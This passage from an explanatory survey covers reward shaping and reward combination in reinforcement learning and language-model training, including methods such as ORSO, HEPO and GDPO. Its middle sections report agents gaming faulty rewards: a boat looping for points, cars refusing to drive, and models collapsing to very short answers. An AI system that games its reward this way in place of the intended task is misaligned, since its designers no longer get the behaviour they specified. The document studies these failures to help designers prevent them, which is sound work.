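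Zeng and colleagues prove that the weights approach a point where no small change would help, which may not be the best set of weights. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and relies on several technical assumptions. Halving the guaranteed bound on the remaining error (the squared slope of the outer objective) takes about 1,000 times as many samples. If the program permanently rewards the policy for some randomness, halving the bound takes only 8 times as many samples, but the solution is then for a slightly different problem. The experiments placed a goal in a small grid and trained a language model to write cheerful tweets, so they don't show how well the method combines shaping signals.

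### Giving the best candidates more training

A designer with sixteen candidate rewards may not want to mix them at all, only to find the best one without paying for sixteen full training runs. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, treat this as a *bandit problem*, the standard model of a gambler who must learn which slot machine pays best while playing. The program works as follows:

1. A language model writes K reward functions, and the program discards any that crash or return invalid numbers.
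2. Each reward function gets its own policy.
3. In each round, a selection rule picks one reward function, and its policy trains on it for about a hundredth of a normal training run.
4. The program measures that policy's main return and updates its record for the reward function.
5. At the end, it returns the policy with the highest main return.

Between batches, the language model can also replace the candidates, writing half of the new ones from scratch and half as variations on the best so far.

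The policies here train only on the generated rewards, and the method uses the main reward to compare them, so this is usually reward replacement rather than shaping. The policies also stay separate, so in mountain car the method could choose between a policy trained on position and one trained on height, but it couldn't start a policy on position and switch it to height later.

Ordinary bandit rules can commit to one option too early, as they can with Satsangi and Behboudian's advisers, because the policies are still improving. Afshar and Pacchiano (2025), in *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection*, showed this when choosing among five learning rates for PPO. UCB, a common bandit rule, committed to a learning rate that was best early on but then levelled off, while others would have kept improving.

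The rule that worked best for ORSO, called D³RB, estimates how quickly each candidate's *regret* grows. Regret is the total shortfall in main return compared with the best possible policy. The program always trains the candidate with the lowest d√n, where n is the number of rounds the candidate has had and d is its estimated regret coefficient. All candidates start with the same d, so at first they take turns. If a candidate falls further behind the best one than its current d allows, the program doubles its d, and candidates that keep the old value then get about four times as many rounds as it does.

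Afshar and Pacchiano derive that each candidate's share of training is proportional to 1/d², where d is its regret coefficient. Candidates with coefficients of 1, 2 and 4 would get 76, 19 and 5 percent. Weak candidates never drop out completely, so one that starts slowly can still recover.

ORSO's regret bound needs a strong assumption: one candidate must be at least as good as every other, in total main return after the same number of rounds, at every point in training. Its own average return must also never fall. Under these conditions, with high probability, the regret of every candidate is at most

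6d√(n + 1) + 5c√[(n + 1) ln(K ln T / δ)]

where n is now the number of rounds the best candidate has had, d is its regret coefficient, T is the total number of rounds, δ is the allowed chance of failure and c is a constant. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

In the mountain-car results, speed was the best of the three signals both early and late, so the assumption would probably hold for a set of candidates that included it. Of the other two, position was better at the start and height at the end, so neither dominated throughout. D³RB also has a more general guarantee that doesn't need a dominant candidate, but its bound on total regret grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Afshar and Pacchiano call this a barrier to large-scale use.

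Zhang and colleagues tested ORSO on six simulated tasks, including a running humanoid and two robot hands that rotate objects. They used 4, 8 or 16 candidates at a time and a total training budget equal to 5, 10 or 15 normal runs. The baseline trained every candidate for the full length. At the largest budget, ORSO's average main return was 56 percent higher than the baseline's. With a budget of 10 or more runs, it also exceeded the average for hand-designed rewards. They also estimated that ORSO on one graphics processor would match the hand-designed rewards about as soon as the baseline would on up to eight.

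Larger sets of candidate rewards are a harder test of the selection rule. With 96 candidates and a budget of 15 normal training runs, an equal split would give each candidate less than a sixth of a run. On a task with a four-legged robot, D³RB still consistently found a good reward from sets of 48 and 96, while greedier rules did not beat the hand-designed reward on average. The researchers also trained all 96 candidates separately to check the choices. The results are good evidence for the selection rule, but they come from one task. Across the main experiments, 8 candidates with as much training as possible worked best.

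### Setting a floor under the main return

A third approach keeps the extra reward in training but limits how much main reward the agent can give up for it. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) developed one such method, EIPO, for exploration bonuses in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. EIPO maximises the main reward plus the bonus, while requiring the policy to earn as much main reward as the best policy trained on the main reward alone. That best return isn't known in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the main reward and uses it as the standard.

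Across 61 Atari games, a fixed bonus had a 49 percent chance of beating training without one, while EIPO had a 65 percent chance. EIPO also beat a schedule that steadily reduced the bonus. The influence of the bonus shrank during training in most games but grew in some, so no single schedule would have suited every game.

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, adapt the idea to designers' rules of thumb. Let J(π) be the main return of policy π and H(π) its return from the heuristic reward. Their method, HEPO, solves

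maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where π_H is a policy trained on the heuristic reward alone. The standard way to handle such a condition is to add it to the objective with a multiplier α, which is never negative:

L = J(π) + H(π) + α[J(π) − J(π_H)]

The policy maximises L, while α moves in the direction that lowers it. For the policy, J(π_H) is a fixed number, so maximising L means maximising (1 + α)J(π) + H(π). In practice the agent trains on (1 + α) times the main reward plus the heuristic reward. The slope of L with respect to α is the bracket, J(π) − J(π_H), so a step downhill of size η gives

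α ← max(0, α − η[J(π) − J(π_H)])

If the policy does worse than the heuristics-only policy, the bracket is negative and α rises, which gives the main reward more weight. Once the policy does better, α falls back towards zero. With η = 0.01 and a steady shortfall of 0.5, α would go from 0 to 1 in 200 updates, doubling the weight on the main reward. The working version smooths these updates and trains both policies at once. Each policy collects half the experience and learns from all of it.

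The two methods differ mainly in the floor. If the policy trained on the main reward alone is optimal, any policy that meets EIPO's condition is optimal too. But in a hard robot task with a sparse reward, the policy trained on the main reward may never succeed, which leaves the floor close to zero. HEPO's floor depends on how well the heuristics work. If a heuristic is so bad that π_H never completes the task, every policy meets the condition, α stays at zero and the agent trains on the plain sum with the bad heuristic at full weight. HEPO's constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that it will beat an agent trained on the main reward alone.

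### Twenty-nine robot tasks and twelve students

Lee and colleagues compared these methods on 29 simulated robot tasks whose heuristic rewards experts had already refined. HEPO was the only method to improve on a policy trained on the heuristics alone, with a 62 percent chance of beating it. The plain sum of both rewards, EIPO, and Cheng and colleagues' heuristic-guided learning all did slightly worse than the heuristics alone, though EIPO and heuristic-guided learning beat training on the main reward alone. When the researchers gave HEPO the same floor as EIPO on three of the tasks, its performance dropped markedly.

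In some of these tasks, the heuristic reward already includes the main reward. For the four-legged robot, the main reward is progress towards a target, and the heuristic adds terms for staying upright, facing the right way and saving energy. HEPO then works partly by increasing the weight on progress relative to the other terms.

A second study used less polished rewards. Twelve graduate students with varying experience each had a short time to write a heuristic reward for training a robot arm to open a cabinet. The researchers had one group of students work with HEPO and the other with PPO, so that the rewards would not all be tailored to one algorithm. The main reward was 1 for opening the drawer far enough and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained several methods on all twelve rewards. The table scales scores so that a random policy gets 0 and PPO with the experts' reward gets 1.

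| Method | Score | Chance of beating heuristics only |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics only | 0.44 | – |
| Heuristic-guided learning | 0.00 | 33% |
| Potential-based shaping | 0.00 | 22% |
| HEPO | 0.94 | 73% |

HEPO did significantly better than heuristics alone on nine of the twelve rewards. Some of the students' rewards had sensible terms but poor weights. One set the penalty for large movements at 1, where the experts had used 7.5.

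Two rewards had a more basic mistake, a wrong sign on the distance term, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO's overall score of 0.94 is little guide to how well it worked with these two, because the score is an average that leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs. The two rewards account for only a sixth of the runs, so HEPO could have failed on both without lowering the score much. Across all twelve rewards, HEPO's results correlated strongly (0.9) with those of heuristics alone, so it still depended on the quality of the reward.

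The comparison also doesn't establish where the gain came from. HEPO received the main reward while the heuristics-only agent didn't, and the table has no row for an agent trained on the plain sum of the main and heuristic rewards. On the 29 expert rewards the plain sum didn't help, which suggests that the constraint matters. But with badly weighted rewards, adding a bonus for opening the drawer might have recovered part of the difference.

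### Why potential-based shaping scored zero

The potential-based baseline used each heuristic reward h as its own potential, so the agent trained on

r + γhₜ₊₁ − hₜ

This is an unusual choice of potential, because Ng, Harada and Russell's ideal potential is the return an agent can expect from a state, whereas h is the reward for a single step. Suppose h is 1 when the robot's hand is at the drawer handle and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.99. As a plain reward, h gives 1 on every step the hand stays there, up to a discounted total of 100. As a potential, it gives 0.99 on arrival and then subtracts 0.01 on each step the hand stays. The designers chose the size of h for use as a plain reward, so it may be far too small for a potential. Heuristic-guided learning is also designed to use an estimate of future returns, but in this comparison it used the same per-step reward.

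The penalty for large movements causes a worse problem. It makes h depend on the action as well as the state, and the formula subtracts the current h. If a strong push has a penalty of 0.2, h is 0.2 lower for that push, so subtracting it makes the immediate shaped reward 0.2 *higher*. If the strong push and a gentler, unpenalised one have equal true Q-values, the strong push has a shaped Q-value 0.2 higher. Look-ahead advice corrects this by adding the potential back when the agent chooses an action, but the baseline's training objective has no such correction.

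On the 29 tasks, this baseline did no better than the main reward alone. The results show that a designer can't put an existing dense reward into the potential-based formula and expect the same guidance. They are little evidence about potentials built for the purpose, such as the distance and angle potentials in the pursuit game. Lee and colleagues go too far when they conclude from these tasks that the invariance guarantee rarely holds in practice, because the guarantee doesn't cover learning speed and, when potentials depend on the action, it holds only with the correction.

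### What the main reward has to provide

All of these methods need the agent to earn some main reward before they can correct anything. If every policy scores zero, changing the weights doesn't affect the main return, ORSO's candidates tie, and HEPO's multiplier doesn't change. Until the first success, the agent depends on its initial signals and weights. The main return must also be easy to measure, since ORSO checks it after every round. This is simple in a simulator but could be difficult if each measurement needed a real robot or a human judge.

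An incomplete main reward is harder to notice. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the signal penalised simulated robots for using too much force at their joints. Earlier research had used the same limit as a safety constraint, but the main reward left it out. On a hopping robot, the program first reduced the force and then raised it again, because gentle movements earned less main reward. This was a success by the researchers' standard, which was the main reward alone. But a designer who wanted gentle movements for safety would have seen the program learn to ignore the only term that encouraged them.

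For the humanoid, ORSO selected a reward based only on speed towards the target, while the hand-designed reward includes terms for posture, energy use and joint limits. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to write a main reward for qualities such as a "nice" gait. They suggest learning one from people's preferences or from a model that judges video. The selection would then be only as reliable as the learned reward.

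## How does a badly specified shaping signal change the learned behaviour?

If a shaping signal without an invariance guarantee changes which policy is best, further training brings the agent closer to the wrong behaviour. Even if the best policy stays the same, the signal can trap the learner in a worse one.

### Bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly

The bicycle that rode in circles was exploiting a bonus it could earn on every lap. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar case in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its laps to hit them as they came back. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet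 it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

In the boat race, the game score was the agent's only reward, and the game doesn't directly reward progress round the course. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. However, there was no correct main reward for these points to supplement, so giving the targets a smaller weight would not have helped. This example is better evidence about a faulty main reward than about shaping, although the mechanism is the same.

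When the main reward is for finishing, a designer can calculate whether looping forever is worth more than finishing. If one lap takes k steps and earns a discounted total of L, repeating it forever is worth L / (1 − γᵏ). At γ = 0.99, repeating a 20-step lap that earns 1 is worth about 5.5, which is more than any smaller finishing reward. Rewarding each target only once removes the incentive to loop.

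### Rewards that make finishing costly

A reward for every step spent in a good state also discourages the agent from finishing, because the reward stops when the episode ends. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) call this *survival bias* in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. In the imitation methods they study, a reward for acting like an expert replaces the main reward.

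Suppose each expert action earns R and any other action earns 0. One step from the goal, the expert's action earns R and ends the episode. An agent that keeps stepping aside and then back earns R on every second step, for a discounted total of γR / (1 − γ²). This is more than R whenever γ is above 0.618, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 50R. If the same reward were a shaping signal, the main reward for finishing would have to be about 49R to make finishing as good as continuing to step back and forth.

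In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) saw a similar problem in a driving simulator when they tested a popular reward that adds separate terms for speed, position and orientation. A car waiting at a red light earned the full reward for speed, because zero was the right speed there. The simulator's lights were red for long periods and green only briefly, so some cars learned to sit through the green light and wait for the next red one. Many later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights.

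The researchers replaced the sum with a reward for the percentage of the route completed, so a car can never collect more than 100 percent, however long it drives. Minor violations such as speeding reduce this reward, and a collision ends the episode. The next table gives the average driving score over five training runs for two *mini-batch* sizes (the amount of experience used for each update).

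| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of several terms | 34 | 2 |
| Route completed | 21 | 38 |

On many routes, the cars trained with the larger mini-batch and the summed reward got stuck in a policy of not driving, which preserved their position and orientation rewards. The task and the reward were the same for both mini-batch sizes, so the best policy was also the same. The drop from 34 to 2 therefore happened because the learner got stuck in a suboptimal policy.

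### Penalties that make giving up attractive

A penalty on every step encourages an agent to hurry, but it also makes any way of ending the episode more attractive. Suppose a goal 20 steps away gives a reward of 10, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and a pit one step away ends the episode with no reward. Going straight to the goal is better than jumping into the pit if the penalty is below about 0.48 per step. But early in training, when the agent still needs 200 steps to find the goal, jumping into the pit is better once the penalty exceeds 0.016. A penalty of 0.05 would therefore teach the agent to jump into the pit early in training, even though going straight to the goal is still the best policy.

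Jena and colleagues call this *termination bias* and tested it in small grid worlds. Negative rewards helped when reaching the goal was the only way to end the episode, and in the simpler tasks even a constant penalty taught the agent to reach the goal. In another task, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. Agents with negative rewards learned poor policies in tasks like this. Rewards that could be positive or negative worked better, though each result is an average of only three runs.

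### Wrong signs and wrong weights

A distance term with the wrong sign, as in two of the student-written rewards for the HEPO experiments, gives the agent more reward the farther it is from its target. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and the designer means to subtract 0.01 per step for each cell of distance but adds it by mistake. At γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still ten cells away receives 0.1 per step, for a discounted return of 10. Walking to the goal gives a return of only about 9.6, and retreating to a distance of twenty cells would eventually give 0.2 per step.

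Even when shaping terms have the right signs, badly chosen weights can produce poor trade-offs. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. They found clear shaping in 13, such as rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and penalties for changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They examined eight of those 13 closely, and none explicitly separated its shaping from its main reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

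They then compared how each reward function would score a car that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate this for nine reward functions, and seven scored the crashing car higher.

A finer test finds the risk at which driving and staying parked are equally good. If p is the probability of a successful drive, the two are equal when

return(parked) = p × return(success) + (1 − p) × return(crash)

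With returns of 0 for staying parked, 10 for success and −5 for a crash, the reward favours driving unless more than two in three drives end in a crash. Lowering that limit to one crash in 10,000 drives would require a crash return of about −100,000. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions favoured driving at up to about 2,000 times the crash rate that the researchers roughly estimated for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety isn't the right standard.

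Simply raising the crash penalty can teach a car that drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and increasing it to its proper value as the car improves. The smaller penalties serve as temporary shaping, and training ends on the correct objective.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports how the weight of an exploration bonus affected learning. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a five-by-five grid, and the bonus rewarded unfamiliar observations. Without the bonus, the agent succeeded in almost every episode. At a weight of 0.01, it succeeded every time by the end of training, but at 0.1 it succeeded 15 percent of the time, and at 0.5 less than 5 percent.

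### Two harmless bonuses that do harm together

Shaping signals that each leave the best policy unchanged when tested alone can still change it when a designer adds them together. Suppose an agent is one step from a goal that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. One signal adds 0.06 for every step the agent spends near the goal, and another adds 0.06 for every step it spends facing the goal. The agent can collect both by standing still. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever with only one bonus is worth 0.06 / (1 − 0.99) = 6, which is less than 10, so the agent finishes. With both bonuses, waiting is worth 12, so the best policy is never to finish.

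The discount factor determines how much bonus the task can tolerate. Finishing at once pays 10 in every row of this table.

| γ | Waiting with one bonus | Waiting with both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.995 | 12 | 24 |

Either bonus alone stops the agent from finishing at γ = 0.995, but a designer who tests both at γ = 0.98 would see nothing wrong.

Averaging the signals instead of adding them prevents this failure. If the same policy is best under R + F₁ and under R + F₂, it is also best under any weighted average of the two, because a policy's return under the average is the average of its returns. In the example, weights of one half give a total bonus of 0.06 per step, and waiting is worth 6 again. The weights must add up to 1, so a designer who adds a third signal has to reduce the weights of the others. Averaging doesn't help if one of the signals changes the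 best policy by itself, unless the other signals offset it.

### How experts end up with the wrong reward

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with reinforcement-learning experience, most of them graduate students, design rewards for a small grid world. The agent has 200 steps and scores a point for each one on which it isn't hungry. Food is in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on each step it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty. Participants chose a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst, along with a learning algorithm and its settings.

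The available algorithms could learn from the plain score, but 97 percent of participants shaped the reward anyway. In 53 percent of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. One participant assigned 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever.

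A rough calculation shows why. If the food is nine steps from the water and thirst returns after ten steps, the average delay, a trip to the food and back earns 0.3 on each of the nine steps out, 1 for a single step of eating and −1 on each of the nine thirsty steps back, for a total of −5.3. Drinking for the same 19 steps earns 5.7.

Most participants (83 percent) chose reward values by judging how good each state was. Only 30 percent mentioned how rewards would add up over time. Booth and colleagues think the invalid rewards arose mainly because participants neglected this accumulation.

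Designing a reward by trial and error can also fit it too closely to one algorithm or setting. In one experiment, researchers trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the real score. The rankings at discount factors γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. These scores also reflect how fast the agents learned, so a fall in rank doesn't prove that the best policy changed.

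### Failures in rewards written by language models

Wang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, to write shaping rewards for 13 simulated tasks. In most conditions they trained ten agents, each with its own generated reward. They also tested a version in which the model revised its code up to three times after short trial runs. The table gives final success rates, in percent, for five of the grid tasks.

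| Task | No shaping | First attempt | After revision | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| Key and corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Key and door, 5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Gap in lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The model's first attempts helped where the unshaped agent usually failed and hurt performance where it already succeeded fairly often. On the larger key-and-door grid, the standard deviation was 47 points, so most runs must have either almost completely succeeded or almost completely failed. To find out why, the researchers trained agents on each of five reward functions with each of five random seeds. They attributed 96 percent of the variation to the choice of reward function, with an uncertainty range of 66 to 100 percent.

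One common error was *reward flooding*, where small rewards on every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for every forward step, and its agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5 percent of the time. The reward for finishing is at most 1 in these grid worlds, while 0.02 on every step forever is worth 2 at γ = 0.99. The other common error was misreading the environment's interface, for example confusing the numbers that stand for actions. When the prompt fully described the interface, the accepted functions no longer used invalid actions or undocumented data.

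Revision seems to have worked largely because the prompts listed common mistakes. On the corridor task, agents reached 11.5 percent when the model was given only the numbers from the trial runs. A general list of errors to avoid raised this to 70.7 percent, and adding a specific diagnosis raised it to 86.7 percent, though the second increase was not statistically significant. When the first attempt was given the full interface description and the same warnings, revision brought no statistically significant improvement in any of six comparisons, which covered three models on two tasks.

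### Checks and their blind spots

In a task small enough to list every state, a planning algorithm can compute the best policy for the shaped reward, and the designer can check whether that policy also earns the highest possible main return. This finds any loop that earns more shaped reward than finishing the task, but only for the layout and discount factor tested. Using this method, Booth and colleagues found that 83 percent of the participants' rewards were valid with food and water in adjacent corners, but only 47 percent with them in opposite corners. In larger tasks, a designer can calculate the shaped return for finishing, standing still, looping and ending early. This takes no training, but it would miss a loop nobody thought of, such as the one in the lagoon.

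Plotting the main return and each signal separately during training can reveal a bonus that keeps rising while the main return stalls. Success rates are a poor substitute for the main return. In the two-bonus example with a limit of 100 steps, an agent that tracks time would wait 99 steps and then finish. Its success rate would be 100 percent, but its discounted main return would be 3.7 instead of 10.

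Automatic warnings based on such plots can be wrong, because useful shaping can also produce a high shaped return with little success early on. Turning off Wang and colleagues' warning about this pattern raised success on the corridor task from 71 to 100 percent in a test with three runs per version. In their running tasks, which had no success criterion, the warning appeared after every trial and led the model to remove useful terms.

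These plots also can't show a fault in the main reward. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), simulated humanoid robots learned to walk and crawl with model-written rewards. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's own reward, but two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Another robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

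Comparing a shaped run with an unshaped one measures the overall effect of shaping, but almost any signal looks good if the unshaped learner nearly always fails. Both runs also need the same amount of training. On a hopping robot, Wang and colleagues' original revision method reached a return of 525 after 1,600 episodes, including its trial runs, while an unshaped agent reached 453 after 1,000. With 1,600 episodes, the unshaped agent reached 882.

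Removing one signal at a time can misidentify the cause. With two bonuses of 0.06, removing either one makes the agent finish, so each seems to be the cause. With three, waiting is worth 18, and removing any one still leaves 12, enough to keep the agent waiting, so none of them seems to be the cause. Finding the cause may require testing combinations, and five signals have 32. Testing each signal alone also helps. When Wang and colleagues added the exploration bonus to the model-written reward on the larger key-and-door grid, success fell from 58.3 to 0.1 percent. Agents with the exploration bonus alone also scored 0.1 percent, so that bonus could account for all the harm without any conflict between the two signals.

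Fading out the shaping signals makes the main reward the only objective by the end of training. In the two-bonus example, finishing becomes the best policy once the weight on both bonuses falls below about 0.83. If the main return rises as the signals fade, they were probably reducing it. If the return doesn't change, the signals may have been harmless, or the agent may have stopped exploring and never discovered that finishing now gives a higher return.

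A reward that passes every check with one agent may fail with a more capable one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found that more capable agents often earned more of a faulty reward and less of the true one. Sometimes the true reward dropped suddenly once capability passed a threshold. A designer therefore needs to repeat the checks after switching to a stronger algorithm, a larger network or a longer training run.

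## How are several rewards combined when training language models?

A language model usually writes a whole answer before a program scores it. The program often gives separate scores for correctness, following a required format, length, and valid calls to outside tools such as a database. Developers commonly add these scores and rescale the total. This rescaling can erase the difference between earning one reward and earning two, or let a minor reward dominate training.

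### From scores to advantages

In *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program compares them with one another. If r is an answer's total reward, its *advantage* is

A = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO, the older standard method, trains a second network to estimate the expected return. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO saves memory by comparing each answer with its group instead.

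Only differences in reward within a group matter. If correctness is the only reward and every answer is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is the sparse-reward problem again, and adding other rewards is one way to address it.

Some of these extra rewards are shaping signals and others are aims in their own right. Partial credit on a long task is shaping if only finished work counts in the end. So is a reward for code that runs without crashing, if the developer cares only about passing tests. A format reward can be either. Software can't execute a malformed tool call, so format is part of that task, whereas tags around a maths answer may only help the grading program find it. Brevity is usually a real aim because long answers cost more to produce, and a developer might accept slightly lower accuracy for much shorter ones. But a shaping signal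 that permanently lowers accuracy has failed.

### What happens when the scores are added first

The NVIDIA paper *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how GRPO loses information when it adds rewards before rescaling them. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. The first earns nothing, and the second earns either one point or both.

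| Total rewards | GRPO advantages | Each reward rescaled separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

Doubling the gap also doubles the standard deviation, so GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases. GDPO, the method the paper proposes, computes a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them. It then rescales the sums across the whole batch of prompts so that they don't grow as developers add rewards.

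GRPO also can't distinguish answers that reach the same total in different ways, as *BalCapRL* (2026) proves in general. Here is a group of four answers:

| Answer | Correct | Well formatted | GRPO | GDPO before batch rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | −1.50 | −1.37 |

GDPO gives the correct answer more credit here only because correct answers are rarer than well-formatted ones in this group. If well-formatted answers were rarer, a wrong but well-formatted answer would get more credit than a correct one.

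GDPO still loses some distinctions. Liu and colleagues write that it would give non-zero advantages to three answers with correctness scores of 1, 1 and 0 and format scores of 0, 0 and 1, where GRPO gives only zeros. This is true of each reward taken alone, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so they add up to zero when the rewards are weighted equally.

### How much GDPO helps

Liu and colleagues first trained two small models to call tools, with five runs per method. GDPO raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and its share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. The larger model gained 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correctly formatted answers.

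Part of this gain may come from a change in the relative weights of the rewards. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so a plain sum favoured correctness. Rescaling each reward separately gives them equal influence, but the experiment did not test GRPO with the rewards on matching scales.

In a coding task, the model earned rewards for passing tests and for keeping correct answers short. It passed 1 to 3 percentage points more tests on four benchmarks when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. Adding a reward for code that runs without errors reduced the share of faulty programs under GDPO from 13.2 to 2.5 percent on one benchmark. But GDPO's pass rate fell slightly on all four, so the new reward did not work as a shaping signal for the tests. With GRPO, the same addition raised the pass rate on three of the four.

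Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide an outside comparison in *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*. GDPO beat GRPO by 2.0 and 0.6 points on two models that translate questions into database queries, but by only 0.3 and 0.1 points on two models that follow detailed instructions. Several of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. GDPO's advantage seems real in some tasks but is often small.

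### Giving each reward to the words it concerns

GDPO still gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a model fills in a tool call's arguments correctly but omits a required tag, the format penalty also makes those arguments less likely. Zhai and colleagues' method, MRTPO, directs each reward mainly to the tokens that affected it.

Each scoring program relies on some information, such as the required format, an error message or a reference answer. MRTPO feeds the finished answer back through the model twice, once with all of this information in the prompt and once with one reward's information removed. It then measures how much the model's prediction changes at each token. A token whose prediction changes a lot is relevant to that reward. The reward's advantage at each token is multiplied by

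(1 − β) + β × (token's relevance ÷ average relevance)

The researchers set β to 0.5. A token with three times the average relevance therefore gets twice the usual advantage, and an irrelevant one gets half. The multipliers average 1 over the answer, so the method redistributes credit without changing the total.

MRTPO raised average accuracy on database queries by 1.3 and 1.6 points compared with GDPO. It helped most on instructions with five to thirteen requirements, where it gained 2.4 and 3.2 points on a test with unfamiliar requirements. On tool calling, which had only two rewards, the main benefit was faster learning. After ten training steps, the smaller model produced the right format 97 percent of the time with MRTPO and 2 percent with GDPO, although final accuracy was similar.

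Shuffling the multipliers among the tokens removed the gain on database queries, which is good evidence that giving credit to the right tokens matters. The extra passes made each training step 10 to 20 percent slower. The method can't help with a length reward, because no particular word makes an answer too long.

### When a length reward displaces correctness

Liu and colleagues also trained three models on maths problems, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens, so a short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one. The table gives percentage accuracy on AIME, a difficult maths competition, with the percentage of answers over the limit in brackets.

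| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |

Every model was less accurate on AIME after training, though accuracy fell less with GDPO than with GRPO. On the other four benchmarks, accuracy mostly held steady or rose. The smallest model learned the easier objective, length, first. Its length reward nearly reached the maximum within 100 steps, while correctness dropped.

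Reducing the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7B model exceeded the length limit, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly made it do so more often. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better, because a long correct answer then earns 1 and a short wrong one earns 0. With this change, GDPO reached 57.7 percent on AIME, above the model's accuracy before training, and 12.3 percent of its answers exceeded the limit.

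Lowering the weight on a secondary reward can have no effect when every answer in a group is wrong. Suppose a group has two wrong answers, with length penalties of 0.02 and 0.04. GRPO gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71, the same as if one were right and the other wrong. Dividing the penalties by ten does not change the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which also shrinks tenfold. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) proves this cancellation and reports that training with a prediction reward collapsed at all three weights tested, which spanned a tenfold range. *LEAD* (2026) derives the same cancellation for groups in which every answer is correct.

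In *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, Yu (2026) measured the damage on school maths problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. The model began at about 72 percent accuracy, and Yu ran each version four times.

| Groups used for training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| All groups | 8% |
| Groups whose total rewards differ | 4% |
| Groups with both right and wrong answers | 75% |

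In the first two versions, the model's answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens, too short to include the working. The second filter didn't help because wrong answers of different lengths received different total rewards. The third version kept the length penalty but applied it only where the model also had a correct answer to learn from.

Yu also tried skipping the division by the standard deviation. In single runs, this prevented the collapse even when the model trained on all groups. But when Liu and colleagues made the same change in their tool-calling task, the model never learned the format. Without the division, a small reward stays small, so the model is less distracted by it but may also fail to learn from it when it needs to.

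The effect also depends on the type of shortcut. Accuracy didn't collapse when Yu rewarded wrong answers for being longer or for using the expected format, although these were also single runs. Longer answers still contain the reasoning that extremely short ones leave out.

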